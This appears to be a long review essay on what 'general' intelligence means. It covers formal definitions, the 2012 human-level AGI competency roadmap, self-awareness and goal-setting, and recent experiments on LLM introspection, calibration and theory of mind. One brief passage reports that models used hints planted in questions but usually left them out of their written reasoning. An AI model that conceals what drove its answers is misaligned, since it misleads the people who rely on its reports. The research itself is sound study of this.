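The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* develops a similar idea. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface of the sea, but neither could survive in the other's environment. People have flown faster than the falcon and dived deeper than the whale in metal vessels they designed, although their ancestors had rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. People must therefore have learned the specific skills this required, because evolution can't have supplied them.

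The supplement concedes that human intelligence is not universal, and says that people can't match the best chess programs within the time limits of a game. Some tasks are out of reach for any mind. If someone picked a long random password and published only a scrambled version that nobody knows how to reverse, a trivial program with the password stored in it would beat every general intelligence at naming it.

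One objection to the argument from sea and air is that building submarines took many people, over generations, with tools and written records. So the argument may show that human societies are general rather than that individual people are. Other social animals have not built submarines, so something about individual human minds presumably made the difference, but the examples don't show how much a person could do alone. Another objection is that if submarines count as human diving, chess programs should count as human chess, which makes LeCun's example much weaker.

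Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Nobody can list the useful things that no human has ever thought of, so a record of human successes is bound to look impressive. This is a good reason not to call people close to universal, but it doesn't weaken the comparison with the falcon and the whale, because that comparison depends only on human successes.

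The no-free-lunch theorems help explain how those successes were possible. Spears and submarines obey the same laws of motion, so a mind that learned about force and weight from spears could apply some of that knowledge to submarines. If water followed unrelated laws, experience on land would have been useless in water.

### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, approaches the question through definitions and proofs. In this framework, anyone who calls an agent an AGI has to specify a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a way to score performance, and a budget of resources such as time, memory and computing power. The agent then has to meet nine conditions, which cover breadth, adaptation, transfer, combining skills, robustness, autonomy, use of tools, accurate confidence in its own success, and respect for constraints.

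The breadth condition, for a task drawn at random from the distribution, is:

P(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ is the lowest score that counts as competent, and δ is the largest share of tasks the agent may fail. If θ is 0.8 and δ is 0.05, an agent must score at least 0.8 on 95 percent of tasks, weighted by how likely each task is.

Majumdar's central theorem is that the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution and not under another. The proof takes one task that the agent does well and one that it does badly, then gives all the probability first to the one and then to the other. Deep Blue would meet the breadth condition if every task were chess and fail it if every task were baking bread. (The proof treats all nine conditions as minimum scores, although transfer and tool use require an improvement. A more careful example could probably fix this.)

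This follows almost directly from defining breadth by a distribution, and Goertzel's weights have the same effect. The proof also exposes a gap in the definition. Majumdar intends the breadth condition to exclude agents competent in only one domain, but they can meet it if the distribution contains only one task. Whoever chooses the distribution therefore has to make sure it is broad.

In a related theorem, Majumdar proves that, for a finite family of tasks, an agent's lowest possible average score across all task distributions equals its score on its worst task. A standard that required success under every distribution would therefore require a good score on every task.

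Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy generality, but the proof does not support this. Suppose the breadth condition tolerates failure on 5 percent of tasks and the agent fails on 2 percent. The agent would still meet the condition unless more than 3 percentage points of probability moved from tasks it can do to tasks it can't. A tiny change would matter only to an agent already at the limit. The theorem also assumes that the agent fails at some task in the family. That is a safe assumption for the family of all computable tasks, but less safe for a smaller family such as routine office work. An agent that could do every task in the family would remain broad under any distribution.

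Other results in the paper have similar problems. The proof that no agent can be robust against every kind of disturbance works only if the robustness condition allows no failures. Majumdar argues that no program could correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI. This argument relies on Rice's theorem, under which no general method can settle non-trivial questions about what programs do. But the theorem applies to programs that may run forever, and Majumdar's agents all have fixed budgets. If the family of tasks is finite, a tester could in principle run each agent on every task.

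The central theorem holds despite these problems, and it is useful for making predictions precise. Majumdar concludes that a prediction of AGI by some date has no formal meaning unless it specifies the tasks. People who make such predictions usually have a rough set in mind, the tasks that people do, so they can fix the problem by writing that set down. Majumdar goes too far in saying that humans "do not satisfy any formal notion of generality", because humans might well satisfy the paper's own definition for a suitable distribution of human tasks.

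### Facts or the word "general"

Much of the dispute is about what "general" means. Hassabis, Goertzel and LeCun all accept that a finite mind has to specialise and that people can't do everything. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", which is close to the conclusion of the argument from sea and air. LeCun uses "general" for an absolute property that nothing has, while Hassabis uses it for the capacity to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

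*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that LeCun denies there is any such thing as AGI but expects machines to eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. Most people would call such a machine an AGI. An SAI, which could learn to beat humans at any human task, would also meet most of the definitions that Goldfeder and colleagues reject.

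Renaming the goal would not settle the whole dispute, because LeCun and Hassabis also disagree about which approaches will work. LeCun thinks that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and calls predictions of AGI within a year or two delusional, while Hassabis counts current large models as general learners. They also differ on whether one broad system can match specialists. Researchers could test this by training a single system on two tasks and comparing it with two specialists that share the same computing budget. The single system should do better if the tasks have enough structure in common, and the specialists should do better if the tasks interfere with each other. The result might well be different for proteins and laundry than for proteins and drug design.

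## The competency list for human-level AGI

Majumdar argues that claims about AGI need a stated set of tasks, and an obvious set to start with is what people can do. Some AGI researchers tried to list these tasks at the AGI Roadmap Workshop at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, in October 2009. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) published the outcome in *AI Magazine* as *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. Goertzel, one of the twelve authors, drew on the paper's list of human competencies again in his 2014 survey.

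The workshop followed others on evaluating human-level AI, which John Laird and Pat Langley had organised in Ann Arbor in late 2008 and in Tempe in early 2009. Itamar Arel had also presented a first roadmap after the 2009 AGI conference. According to Adams and colleagues, the greatest obstacle apart from the technical problems was that researchers had no common framework for comparing results. There were nearly as many designs for AGI as researchers. Almost every project that gave its system a body used its own robot or virtual world, which other groups could not easily reproduce.

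Adams and colleagues thought human abilities were too varied for anyone to devise a fine-grained measure of AGI yet. They adopted Nilsson's overall goal of a machine that can learn most of the jobs people do for pay, then tried to describe what lies between existing programs and that goal.

### Laird and Wray's characteristics and requirements

In *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI* (2010), Laird and Wray listed eight characteristics of environments, tasks and agents that they considered important for human-level intelligence. Adams and colleagues adopted the list with small changes. The examples below involve a hypothetical household robot.

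| | Characteristic | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The environment is complex, and its varied objects have inner structure and affect one another | A cupboard contains a tin, which contains tea bags |
| C2 | The environment changes and is open | A visitor brings a gadget the robot has never seen |
| C3 | Useful regularities occur on several time scales | A kettle boils in minutes, and milk lasts for days |
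| C4 | Other agents affect how well the agent does | Somebody else uses the last clean cup |
| C5 | Tasks can be complex, varied and new | The owner asks for help with a wedding |
| C6 | Interactions between agent, environment and tasks are complex but limited | The robot can see only one room at a time |
| C7 | The agent has limited computing resources | A plate falls before the robot has finished calculating |
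| C8 | The agent exists continuously over a long time | Yesterday's mess is still there today |

Adams and colleagues added openness to C2 so that an agent could not rely on a fixed library of objects and events. They expected the eight characteristics to exclude most narrow AI at the outset. Chess, for instance, has an opponent, but its pieces have no inner structure and the set of pieces is fixed.

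Laird and Wray derived twelve requirements, R0 to R11, from the characteristics. The requirements are for a cognitive architecture, the framework of memories and processes within which a system thinks. An agent meets R0 if it can take on new tasks without anyone reprogramming it. Laird and Wray originally required a fixed structure for all tasks. Adams and colleagues reworded this because a system might grow and change its own structure dramatically, and they objected only to changes that required a programmer. R0 is therefore close to Goertzel's requirement about unforeseen situations.

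Their example of a system that fails R0 is IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Before Watson could work in insurance or a call centre, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it, and people would have had to score data for it. Adams and colleagues compare this to operating on a person's brain for every new kind of task, and distinguish it from educating the system, which R0 allows.

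That distinction is harder to apply to language models. A user who explains a new card game in a message is teaching the model. A developer who trains the model further on thousands of scored examples changes its parameters but not its program. This training looks more like the work Watson would have needed.

R1 is more contentious because it requires the agent to "realize a symbol system". Such a system stores tokens that stand for things, and can combine and rearrange them. With tokens for "cup", "table" and "on", it can represent a cup on a table, or a table on a cup even if it has never encountered one. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed in 1976 that a physical symbol system is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Laird's own architecture, Soar, belongs to the same tradition.

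None of the eight characteristics mentions symbols. An agent facing new tasks in new surroundings probably needs to combine old ideas in new ways, but whether it needs symbols to do so depends on a theory of how minds work. If R1 covers any system that can handle new combinations, today's language models at least largely meet it. If R1 requires explicit symbols inside the machine, it could exclude a neural network that represents everything as patterns of numbers, however capable. That would conflict with Goertzel and Pennachin's view that intelligence is about "what, not how". Adams and colleagues probably did not intend this strict reading, since they count deep learning among the approaches their roadmap should accommodate.

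R2 to R8 concern knowledge the agent must represent and use. It needs knowledge tied to particular senses (R2), such as what a tune sounds like, and large bodies of knowledge on diverse subjects (R3) and at different levels of generality (R4). R5 is "diverse levels of knowledge", which presumably means that the agent should cope when it knows little about a task and use its knowledge when it knows a lot. It also needs beliefs about things it cannot currently perceive (R6), layered knowledge of how to control its own activity (R7), and knowledge about its own thinking (R8).

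R9 requires the agent to vary how long it deliberates, since it may have a moment to catch a glass and a week to plan a journey. R10 requires it to learn in many different ways, and R11 requires it to learn bit by bit while it works. R11 is difficult for a model whose parameters stay fixed after training. Such a model can keep notes, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC-AGI-3, but if somebody deletes them it has to start again. The wording of R11 leaves open whether keeping notes is enough.

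Laird and Wray hypothesised that all twelve requirements were necessary for human-level intelligence, but did not think meeting them would guarantee it. Adams and colleagues more cautiously treated the list as a starting point for discussion, and thought each school of AGI research could have produced a slightly different one.

### A map based on child development

The workshop participants had trouble drawing a roadmap because they could not agree on a starting point or a destination. They settled on human development from birth to adulthood, and plotted it on a chart whose two axes come from the work of the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky.

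Piaget's four stages form the vertical axis. From birth to two, infants learn to grasp, crawl and search for hidden objects. From two to six, children acquire language and mental images but cannot yet coordinate them logically. From six to adolescence, they can reason about classes and numbers. Adolescents begin to use deduction and to reason about hypothetical events.

The horizontal axis comes from Vygotsky's theory, which emphasises other people and culture. The axis starts with internalisation, in which a child gradually learns to think silently instead of out loud. The zone of proximal development, the range of things a child can do with help but not yet alone, comes next. The axis ends with what Vygotsky called tools of intellectual adaptation, such as books and calculators, which each culture hands down. Full human-level intelligence is at the far end of both axes.

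The horizontal axis is a weak point. Adams and colleagues introduce Vygotsky's three ideas as concepts and then treat them as stages, but a four-year-old may talk through a puzzle, get help with it and look at a picture book in the same afternoon. A position halfway along this axis is therefore hard to interpret. Even for the vertical axis, they mention a rival view in psychology that emphasises gradual change. For example, short-term memory for random digits improves steadily during early childhood.

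### The fourteen competency areas

The list itself has 14 areas and 73 entries under them.

| Area | Entries |
|---|---|
| Perception | Vision, smell, touch, taste, hearing, combining the senses, sensing one's own body position |
| Action | Physical skills, tool use, navigation, controlling body position |
| Memory | Working, episodic (events), implicit, semantic (facts), procedural (how to do things) |
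| Learning | By imitation, by reinforcement, through dialogue, from media such as textbooks, by experiment |
| Reasoning | Induction, deduction, abduction (inferring a likely explanation), physical, causal, by association |
| Planning | Tactical, strategic, physical, social |
| Attention | Visual, auditory, social, behavioural |
| Motivation | Creating subgoals, motivation based on feelings, deferred gratification, altruism |
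| Emotion | Perceiving, expressing, controlling and understanding emotion, sympathy, empathy |
| Modelling self and other | Self-awareness, awareness of others, relationships, self-control, theory of mind, sympathy, empathy |
| Social interaction | Communication, appropriateness, social inference, cooperation, competition, relationships |
| Communication | Gestures, speech, music, pictures, diagrams, acquiring language, combining these forms |
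| Quantity | Counting things in view, arithmetic with small numbers of things, comparing quantities, measuring with simple tools |
| Building and creation | Constructing objects, forming new concepts, verbal invention, social organisation |

Later lists are shorter: both *A Definition of AGI* (2025) and Burnell and colleagues have ten main abilities.

Adams and colleagues thought a precise list was beyond the science of the time. They were recommending these particular entries less than the method of surveying a wide range of abilities before choosing tests. Without such a survey, someone who has built a simulated room full of blocks will tend to choose tasks that suit that room.

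They also declined to put the areas in order. Robotics and deep-learning groups often began with perception and movement, while groups using logic found it more natural to begin with language and inference, so any order would have favoured one side. However, the developmental map orders the scenarios for testing these abilities, which is somewhat at odds with this neutrality.

### Seven scenarios

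A scenario combines an environment with a set of tasks and assumptions about how the system interacts with its surroundings. Adams and colleagues list seven. They place the last, Nilsson's employment test, in the far corner of the map and describe the other six in more detail.

In general video-game learning, a system plays games its developers have not seen, using only the picture, the sound and a controller. The tester converts the game's score into a signal of pleasure or pain, and records how long the system takes to learn. The games in the 2012 proposal ranged from ones simpler than *Pong* to three-dimensional ones such as *Half-Life*. ARC-AGI-3 tests a similar ability, but with turn-based games on simple grids.

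The preschool scenario puts a robot or a virtual character in a place with blocks, balls and people to talk to. One proposed task is to learn to build a pyramid by imitation and reinforcement, with and without spoken instructions. The system should learn faster with the instructions. Because the task compares two ways of learning, a system could not pass just by having a program that builds pyramids.

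For reading comprehension, the system works through a primary school's reading curriculum and takes the children's tests. Picture books are surprisingly hard because the reader has to match characters in the text with those in the illustrations and recognise actions from a single pose. Later the system has to criticise a text, for example by looking for misinformation. Adams and colleagues admit that this scenario fits some of the characteristics only loosely, since the books do not change and other agents matter only if the curriculum includes group exercises.

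In the story and scene scenario, a system might watch a cartoon and retell it in words, or turn a written story into a film sequence. Children can take the same test, which makes it easier to compare the system with them, but the system does not have to act on its surroundings.

The school scenario places the system in a real high school class as a character on a large screen. It receives a simplified description of the room, so it does not have to recognise speech or faces. If necessary, staff do this work without the students' knowledge. The testers judge how the system solves problems as well as what it learns. They may also survey its classmates and measure whether its presence affects their learning.

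The Wozniak test comes from a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar house. The robot has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. Sample tasks include realising that it has come to the wrong door and working out that a drip pot, unlike a percolator, will work without its top.

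Adams and colleagues thought this test would be extremely difficult to cheat. A developer could store a description of every coffee maker on the market, but programming every movement for every kitchen would cost too much. They expected that any affordable robot that passed could also learn other household chores. But this was a prediction about engineering costs, and a robot that had practised in thousands of simulated kitchens might pass without being able to fold a shirt.

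### The big switch statement

A long list of tasks encourages developers to build what Adams and colleagues call a "big switch statement", in which a simple controller chooses between separate programs written for each task. The hotel robot with 400 routines would work this way.

They do not rule out that human intelligence is like this, but they do not want to encourage the approach. They reply that many of the competencies involve learning and generalisation, so even a switch would have to choose between programs that could each learn a great deal. This answers only part of the objection, because each program might learn well within its own area without transferring anything to the others, and Goertzel's third requirement is about such transfer.

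Their choice of tasks helps more. They recommend a few dozen fairly broad, closely related tasks in an environment the developers do not know in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool. Separate programs would do worse on tasks that draw on several abilities at once. In the coffee test, for example, the robot has to interpret a pointing finger while walking and remembering what the householder asked for.

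### How many items may be missing

Adams and colleagues offer a rough scale, not a pass mark, for systems that do well in several scenarios. Covering a quarter of the competency areas counts as interesting progress, half as very substantial progress, and 90 percent as almost reaching human-level AGI.

Ninety percent of the 14 areas means 13 of them. Because the scale treats the areas as equal, a system that lacked only the ability to learn would be rated as close to human level as one that lacked only the ability to express and understand emotion. Few people would consider these gaps equally serious. A system that could not learn would also violate R10 and R11, which the same article adopts. Counting the 73 entries instead would not solve the problem, because sympathy, empathy and relationships would each be counted twice.

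Goertzel's cognitive synergy argument is another reason to distrust the percentages, since it implies that success on half of the list may be weak evidence about the rest. Adams and colleagues quote a related point from Laird and Wray, that an architecture that meets some of the requirements may not be extendable to the others without losing what it already has. Two systems that each covered half the areas could therefore differ greatly in how close they are to human-level AGI.

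People who can't smell or see are no less generally intelligent, so no single sense on the list can be strictly necessary. Adams and colleagues write that a full AGI must possess certain competencies, but near the end they concede that neither their list nor Laird and Wray's is likely to be necessary or sufficient.

### Human-like or general

The map is based on how children develop, and much of the list, including taste, altruism and deferred gratification, describes what creatures with human bodies and families do. A machine could be generally intelligent without some of these, and an intelligent species that evolved in the deep sea would presumably need a different list.

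The article's title partly meets this objection because it refers to *human-level* AGI. Adams and colleagues point out that a mathematical definition such as Legg and Hutter's would not explain what "human-level" means, even if everyone accepted it. In their view, human intelligence is strongly general but biased towards the kind of environment in which it develops, and nobody has yet described that kind of environment formally. The list is an informal substitute, and a reasonable one for a machine that has to work among people, which will need many of their strengths.

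That defence works better for some entries than for others. The list does not separate the ability a task requires from the way people happen to perform it. A household robot needs to understand when somebody is upset, but that doesn't mean it needs feelings to motivate it. If it notices burning food with a smoke detector, it has solved the problem that smell solves for people, and a tester who insisted on smell would be testing for human likeness.

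Adams and colleagues mention that their scenarios may give too little attention to art and its appreciation, organised social activity such as negotiation and leadership, and work that combines many skills, such as a complex rescue. A later roadmap by Goertzel and Yu, in *From here to AGI*, drops the focus on childhood and proposes developing applications in several fields at once, including genomics and theorem proving, on a single architecture.

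### Reasons for proceeding, and an attempt at a measure

Adams and colleagues went ahead because they thought imperfect comparisons were better than none. Groups with different methods could work on the same scenarios and learn from one another, and outsiders could roughly gauge progress. Researchers could also plan shared tools and study the social effects of AGI more systematically. Adams and colleagues did not want to turn the whole roadmap into a competition, because the organisers would have to decide which tasks came first, and many researchers would lose interest.

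These are good reasons for researchers to share a list of test ideas, but weaker reasons to use it to decide whether a given machine is an AGI.

Goertzel and Yu (2014) later proposed a measure, the APIQ, based on a similar range of abilities. *A cognitive API and its application to AGI intelligence assessment* describes an application programming interface, a standard set of requests that other software can send to an AGI system. The requests correspond to key aspects of human-like intelligence, and the system may use any algorithms to answer them. A system scores higher the better it fulfils these requests with "a compact set of representations and algorithms".

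The compactness criterion is meant to address systems of the "big switch statement" kind. Suppose two systems answer 50 kinds of request correctly, one using a shared memory and a handful of algorithms and the other using 50 unrelated programs. A test of skill would rank them equally, but the first would have the higher APIQ. The first also seems more likely to handle a fifty-first kind of request, though compactness does not guarantee that.

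The measure is harder to apply than the interface. Software that uses the interface receives only the answers, but an evaluator judging compactness has to look inside the system and decide what to count. A language model may use a fairly short program and an enormous number of learned parameters, so it is compact only if the parameters are left out. Goertzel and Yu called the APIQ qualitative and only "in principle quantifiable".

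## Awareness of self and others, and self-control

The competency list groups self-awareness, theory of mind, empathy and self-control under "modelling self and other". These are the list's most disputed entries. Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 preface included self-understanding and self-control in the definition of AGI, while other researchers think a general intelligence could do without them. They disagree partly because each term covers more than one ability.

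### What the terms cover

| Ability | What it involves | Example from a household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Self-model | Information about what one is, what one can do and what state one is in | It does not try to lift the piano |
| Metacognition | Monitoring and steering one's own thinking | It is unsure whose pills these are, so it asks |
| Theory of mind | Attributing beliefs, wishes and intentions to others, and predicting behaviour from them | It expects the owner to look for the keys where the owner left them, although a child has moved them |
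| Empathy | Recognising what someone feels, and also sharing the feeling or caring about it | It notices that a visitor is upset, and is moved by it |
| Self-control | Holding back a response, keeping to a goal, regulating emotion | It stops reaching for a pan on hearing that the pan is hot |

A person can have one of the two parts of empathy without the other. A confidence trickster, for example, may be very good at recognising what a victim feels but not care about it at all.

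The meaning of self-control also varies. Psychologists use the term for the abilities in the table, regardless of how a person acquired them. In *Self in NARS, an AGI System*, Wang, Li and Hammer (2018) apply it only to actions that result from a system's own case-by-case deliberation about itself. If the robot stopped at the word "hot" because an engineer had programmed it to, Wang, Li and Hammer would say that the engineer had made the decision.

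*AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes consciousness, the subjective experience of being in a mental state, from awareness, the ability to represent one's own states and surroundings and reason about them. A robot can register that its battery is low and go to its charger whether or not it feels anything like hunger. Researchers can test for this behavior, but they have no convincing test for whether the robot feels anything.

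### The case for necessity

Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, describes a mind as a system for recognising patterns in itself and the world, especially patterns in which procedures achieve which goals in which contexts. He also hypothesises that "reflection is critical to intelligence". Although he does not derive this from his definition of intelligence, the two are plausibly linked, because whether a procedure works often depends on who carries it out. For example, climbing a ladder is a better way to reach a shelf for a robot with legs than for one on wheels.

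Wang and his co-authors argue similarly from Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation. A program for a single problem can ignore itself, because the answer does not depend on who is solving the problem. A system that faces varied problems needs to know what it can do and how it relates to the things and people around it.

Their own system, NARS, keeps this information under a built-in concept called SELF. At first the concept contains only the operations that NARS can perform. From experience, NARS adds what each operation requires, what it leads to and how other systems respond. NARS stores "I open the door" and "John opens the door" in the same format, so it can imitate John by substituting itself for him. In one demonstration, the researchers told NARS that Michael had sold a car and become rich, then gave it the goal of being rich. NARS derived the goal of selling a car, though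 with low confidence. Examples of people who sold cars and stayed poor would have counted as evidence against the idea.

NARS can also act on its own thinking, for instance by lowering its confidence in a belief or by turning its attention to a concept when no new information has arrived.

Wang and colleagues accept that many systems work without an explicit self-concept. Software can monitor its own algorithms and pick the best one for a problem without representing itself as a whole. Their argument therefore shows that a self-concept is useful to a general system, but not that every general system must have one.

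Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further in their 2023 *Levels of AGI* framework, arguing that generality requires metacognitive abilities, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help. The claim is partly true by definition, since most accounts of generality already include learning new tasks. Knowing when to ask for help is a more interesting requirement, because a system could conceivably learn many things without it.

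*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) offers some evidence that self-knowledge helps AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as search engines and calendars. If a user asks for the capital of France and today's weather there, a good agent answers the first part from memory and looks up only the second. The paper reports a strong positive correlation between making such choices well and succeeding at tasks, although more capable models may be better at both.

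### The case against

Definitions based on performance do not mention an inner model. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, two agents that behave identically get the same score even if only one of them represents itself. Such a definition can't make self-awareness a criterion, but it leaves open whether every high-scoring agent with limited resources would need some self-awareness.

Burnell and colleagues also judge systems by what they accomplish, but they include metacognition and social cognition among their ten faculties. They hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten would probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They treat metacognition as something a system does, such as recognising a mistake and changing its approach. Testers therefore need not find a separate component that does it, which removes much of the conflict between the two sides.

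Views on whether intelligence requires emotion are harder to reconcile. John McCarthy, as Wang and colleagues quote him, considered human-like emotional structures "possible but unnecessary for useful intelligent behavior". Wang and colleagues agree that a machine's emotions need not resemble a person's in detail, but they regard emotion as a necessary part of advanced intelligence because a system with limited time has to judge quickly whether things are going well.

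NARS compares its current situation with its goals to compute a satisfaction value between 0 and 1. When satisfaction is low, NARS concentrates on unmet goals, and when it is high, NARS is more likely to create new ones. Strong desires also lower the confidence NARS needs before it acts, so it can respond quickly. McCarthy would have had little objection to this mechanism. The disagreement is largely about whether to call it emotion, and neither side shows that a general intelligence needs grief or embarrassment.

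Empathy is easier to argue against as a criterion, because a machine could prove theorems, design bridges and explore the sea floor without sharing anybody's feelings. It might also do these jobs without theory of mind if it worked alone and nobody gave it vague instructions.

### Jaeger's demand that a system set its own goals

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), the philosopher and biologist Johannes Jaeger lists seven minimal characteristics of general intelligence: reasoning, problem solving, learning, common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguity, and creating new representations of what one knows. He argues that only the first three can be properly formalised, and that AI research deals only with those.

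Jaeger gives most weight to goals. A living cell constantly makes its own proteins and membranes, which in turn enable it to make more. Its basic goal is to go on existing, and nobody gave it that goal. Jaeger holds that all organisms, from bacteria to humans, can set their own goals because they make themselves in this way. An algorithm can choose between tasks without direct supervision, but it does so on behalf of whoever supplied its instructions, data and objectives. He concludes that AGI is extremely unlikely within the present framework, and predicts that if it ever comes, it will be from a biological laboratory.

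Work on how machines acquire goals suggests one reply to Jaeger. NARS, which Wang and colleagues described five years before Jaeger's paper, derives new goals as means to the ones it receives, and they say the derived goals "may gradually become autonomous". Suppose a robot told to keep a house clean starts keeping the dog out, a goal its owner never gave it, and continues after the owner has stopped caring about the carpets. Jaeger could answer that this goal still goes back to an instruction from outside. But people's goals also go back to things they did not choose, including their genes and upbringing, so an outside origin can't be enough to disqualify a goal, and Jaeger's argument has to rest on self-manufacture instead.

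It is unclear why self-manufacture should matter for generality. Bacteria manufacture themselves but are not generally intelligent. This doesn't contradict Jaeger, who treats self-manufacture as necessary but not sufficient, but it means that self-manufacture adds little to the range of things an organism can do. A machine that could learn every human job, but whose makers had supplied its objectives, would fail a part of Jaeger's test that a bacterium would pass.

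Other researchers treat goal-setting as a matter of degree. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, survey ways to measure how far a system behaves like an agent. Their five dimensions include autonomy and goal-directed behaviour, which covers forming objectives as well as understanding and achieving them. On this view, a system can be more or less of an agent, whereas Jaeger thinks organisms and algorithms differ in kind.

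Jaeger's claim that algorithms can't handle ill-defined situations is easier to test. GPT-6 Astra had to work out what counted as winning in the games of ARC-AGI-3, which looks like a counterexample. Jaeger could say that a grid of coloured cells is still a small world in which everything is well defined, unlike the world organisms live in. But that reply makes it hard to say what an algorithm would have to do to refute the claim.

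### Testing whether a model can report its own state

A language model's description of its own thinking is weak evidence of self-awareness, because its training text is full of people describing theirs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a question. Models used the hints but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning.

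In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey (2026) checked a model's reports against a known internal state. He recorded the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it works, while it responded to a request such as "Tell me about dust". He then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represented dust. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its mind, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything.

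At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20 percent of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards agreeing.

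The model still usually failed. In one trial it denied noticing anything, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported a thought about amphitheatres. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the injections, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

This experiment tests more than what the model says, since its reports depended on a state that Lindsey had changed. But it supports only the claim that the model detected and named the concept. Lindsey warns that the model may have invented other details, such as how the thought felt, and does not claim to have found subjective experience.

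Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspect that models notice only that something is odd. They could not run their test on Lindsey's model, so they used open models. They also added a third condition, in which they told the model in a message that it was obsessed with some subject but left its activations unchanged. When the only choices were "injection" and "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often called the message an injection. When "manipulated text" was added as a choice, neither model could reliably distinguish the message from an injection.

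Singh and colleagues add that accurate reports would not be enough. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold might always be right without representing its own state in any interesting sense.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, designed a test with these objections in mind. The text stays the same in every pair of trials and contains ten labelled words. They inject a concept at one of the ten positions or at none, and the model has to name the position or answer "none". A random guess among the positions would be right 10 percent of the time.

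| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

These averages are somewhat inflated because Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that had worked best in a preliminary round. The averages also combine very different results. With shuffled digits as labels, the LLaMA model gave false positives in 87 percent of the trials that had no change.

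Random patterns of the same strength did not produce accurate reports, so the models were not just reacting to the size of the disturbance. The researchers also found a small group of components that affected whether a model reported a change, and one or two others that helped select the position. They could often make the model name a different position by redirecting the components that helped select it.

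Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal anomaly as introspection, provided the report depends on the internal change and does not merely translate it into words. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own representations. Both groups could accept the same data. Their difference matters little for generality, which depends on what a system can do with information about itself.

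Some models seem to have information about themselves that they can't report. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer to "did anything change" in every usable trial, but its confidence in that answer tended to fall after researchers interfered with the model.

### Knowing what one knows and can do

A more useful kind of self-knowledge is an estimate of whether one's answer is right. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tests and compared their scores with published human results. In one test, the models answered two-choice general knowledge questions and stated their confidence in each answer. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer had received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Assigning confidence at random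 would give about 0.5. People scored 0.714 and the models averaged 0.573.

The models' stated confidence did not reflect all the information available to them. When Hou and colleagues repeated the calculation with the probabilities that the models assigned to the two possible answers, the average for the 48 models with usable data was 0.705, about the human level. Unlike stated confidence, these probabilities are an internal signal, which a model may or may not use.

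In a related test, the models classified strings of letters and bet one or two sweets on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same bet, including Gemma3 27B, which always bet low even though it was right 87 percent of the time. When the researchers changed the labels for the bets, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter almost every time, whichever bet it stood for, so for those models the test mostly measured a preference for a label rather than self-knowledge.

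In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task, and to decide whether to attempt it when failure carried a penalty. Most predicted better than chance, but all were overconfident, and several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their predictions, so their poor choices came from the predictions themselves. Some models became less overconfident after failing.

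Seeing the finished work may not help an AI agent judge whether it succeeded. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that agents' estimates of success were less accurate after an attempt than before it. A person who proofreads an essay right after writing it may have a similar problem.

### Predicting what others believe

Hou and colleagues also used false-belief stories, a standard test of theory of mind. In a typical story, someone puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves, and someone else moves it to a cupboard. To predict where the first person will look, the reader has to keep that person's belief separate from the facts.

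People answered 98 percent of these questions correctly and the models 77 percent. Many of the models are small, however, and only two of the nine largest scored below the human average. Between 16 and 34 models got all 14 main questions right, depending on how the researchers presented the questions. On questions that checked other details of the stories, the models got 30 percent right and people 67 percent.

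The test measures whether a model can draw a conclusion about a belief, not just use words like "thinks". But Hou and colleagues reused the stories from an earlier human study and did not check whether they were in the training data. A model trained on many such stories might do well by recognising the plot.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) separates two kinds of question. Explicit questions ask what a character believes, feels or intends. Applied questions ask the model to use this, for example to predict what the character will do next. The gap is:

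gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

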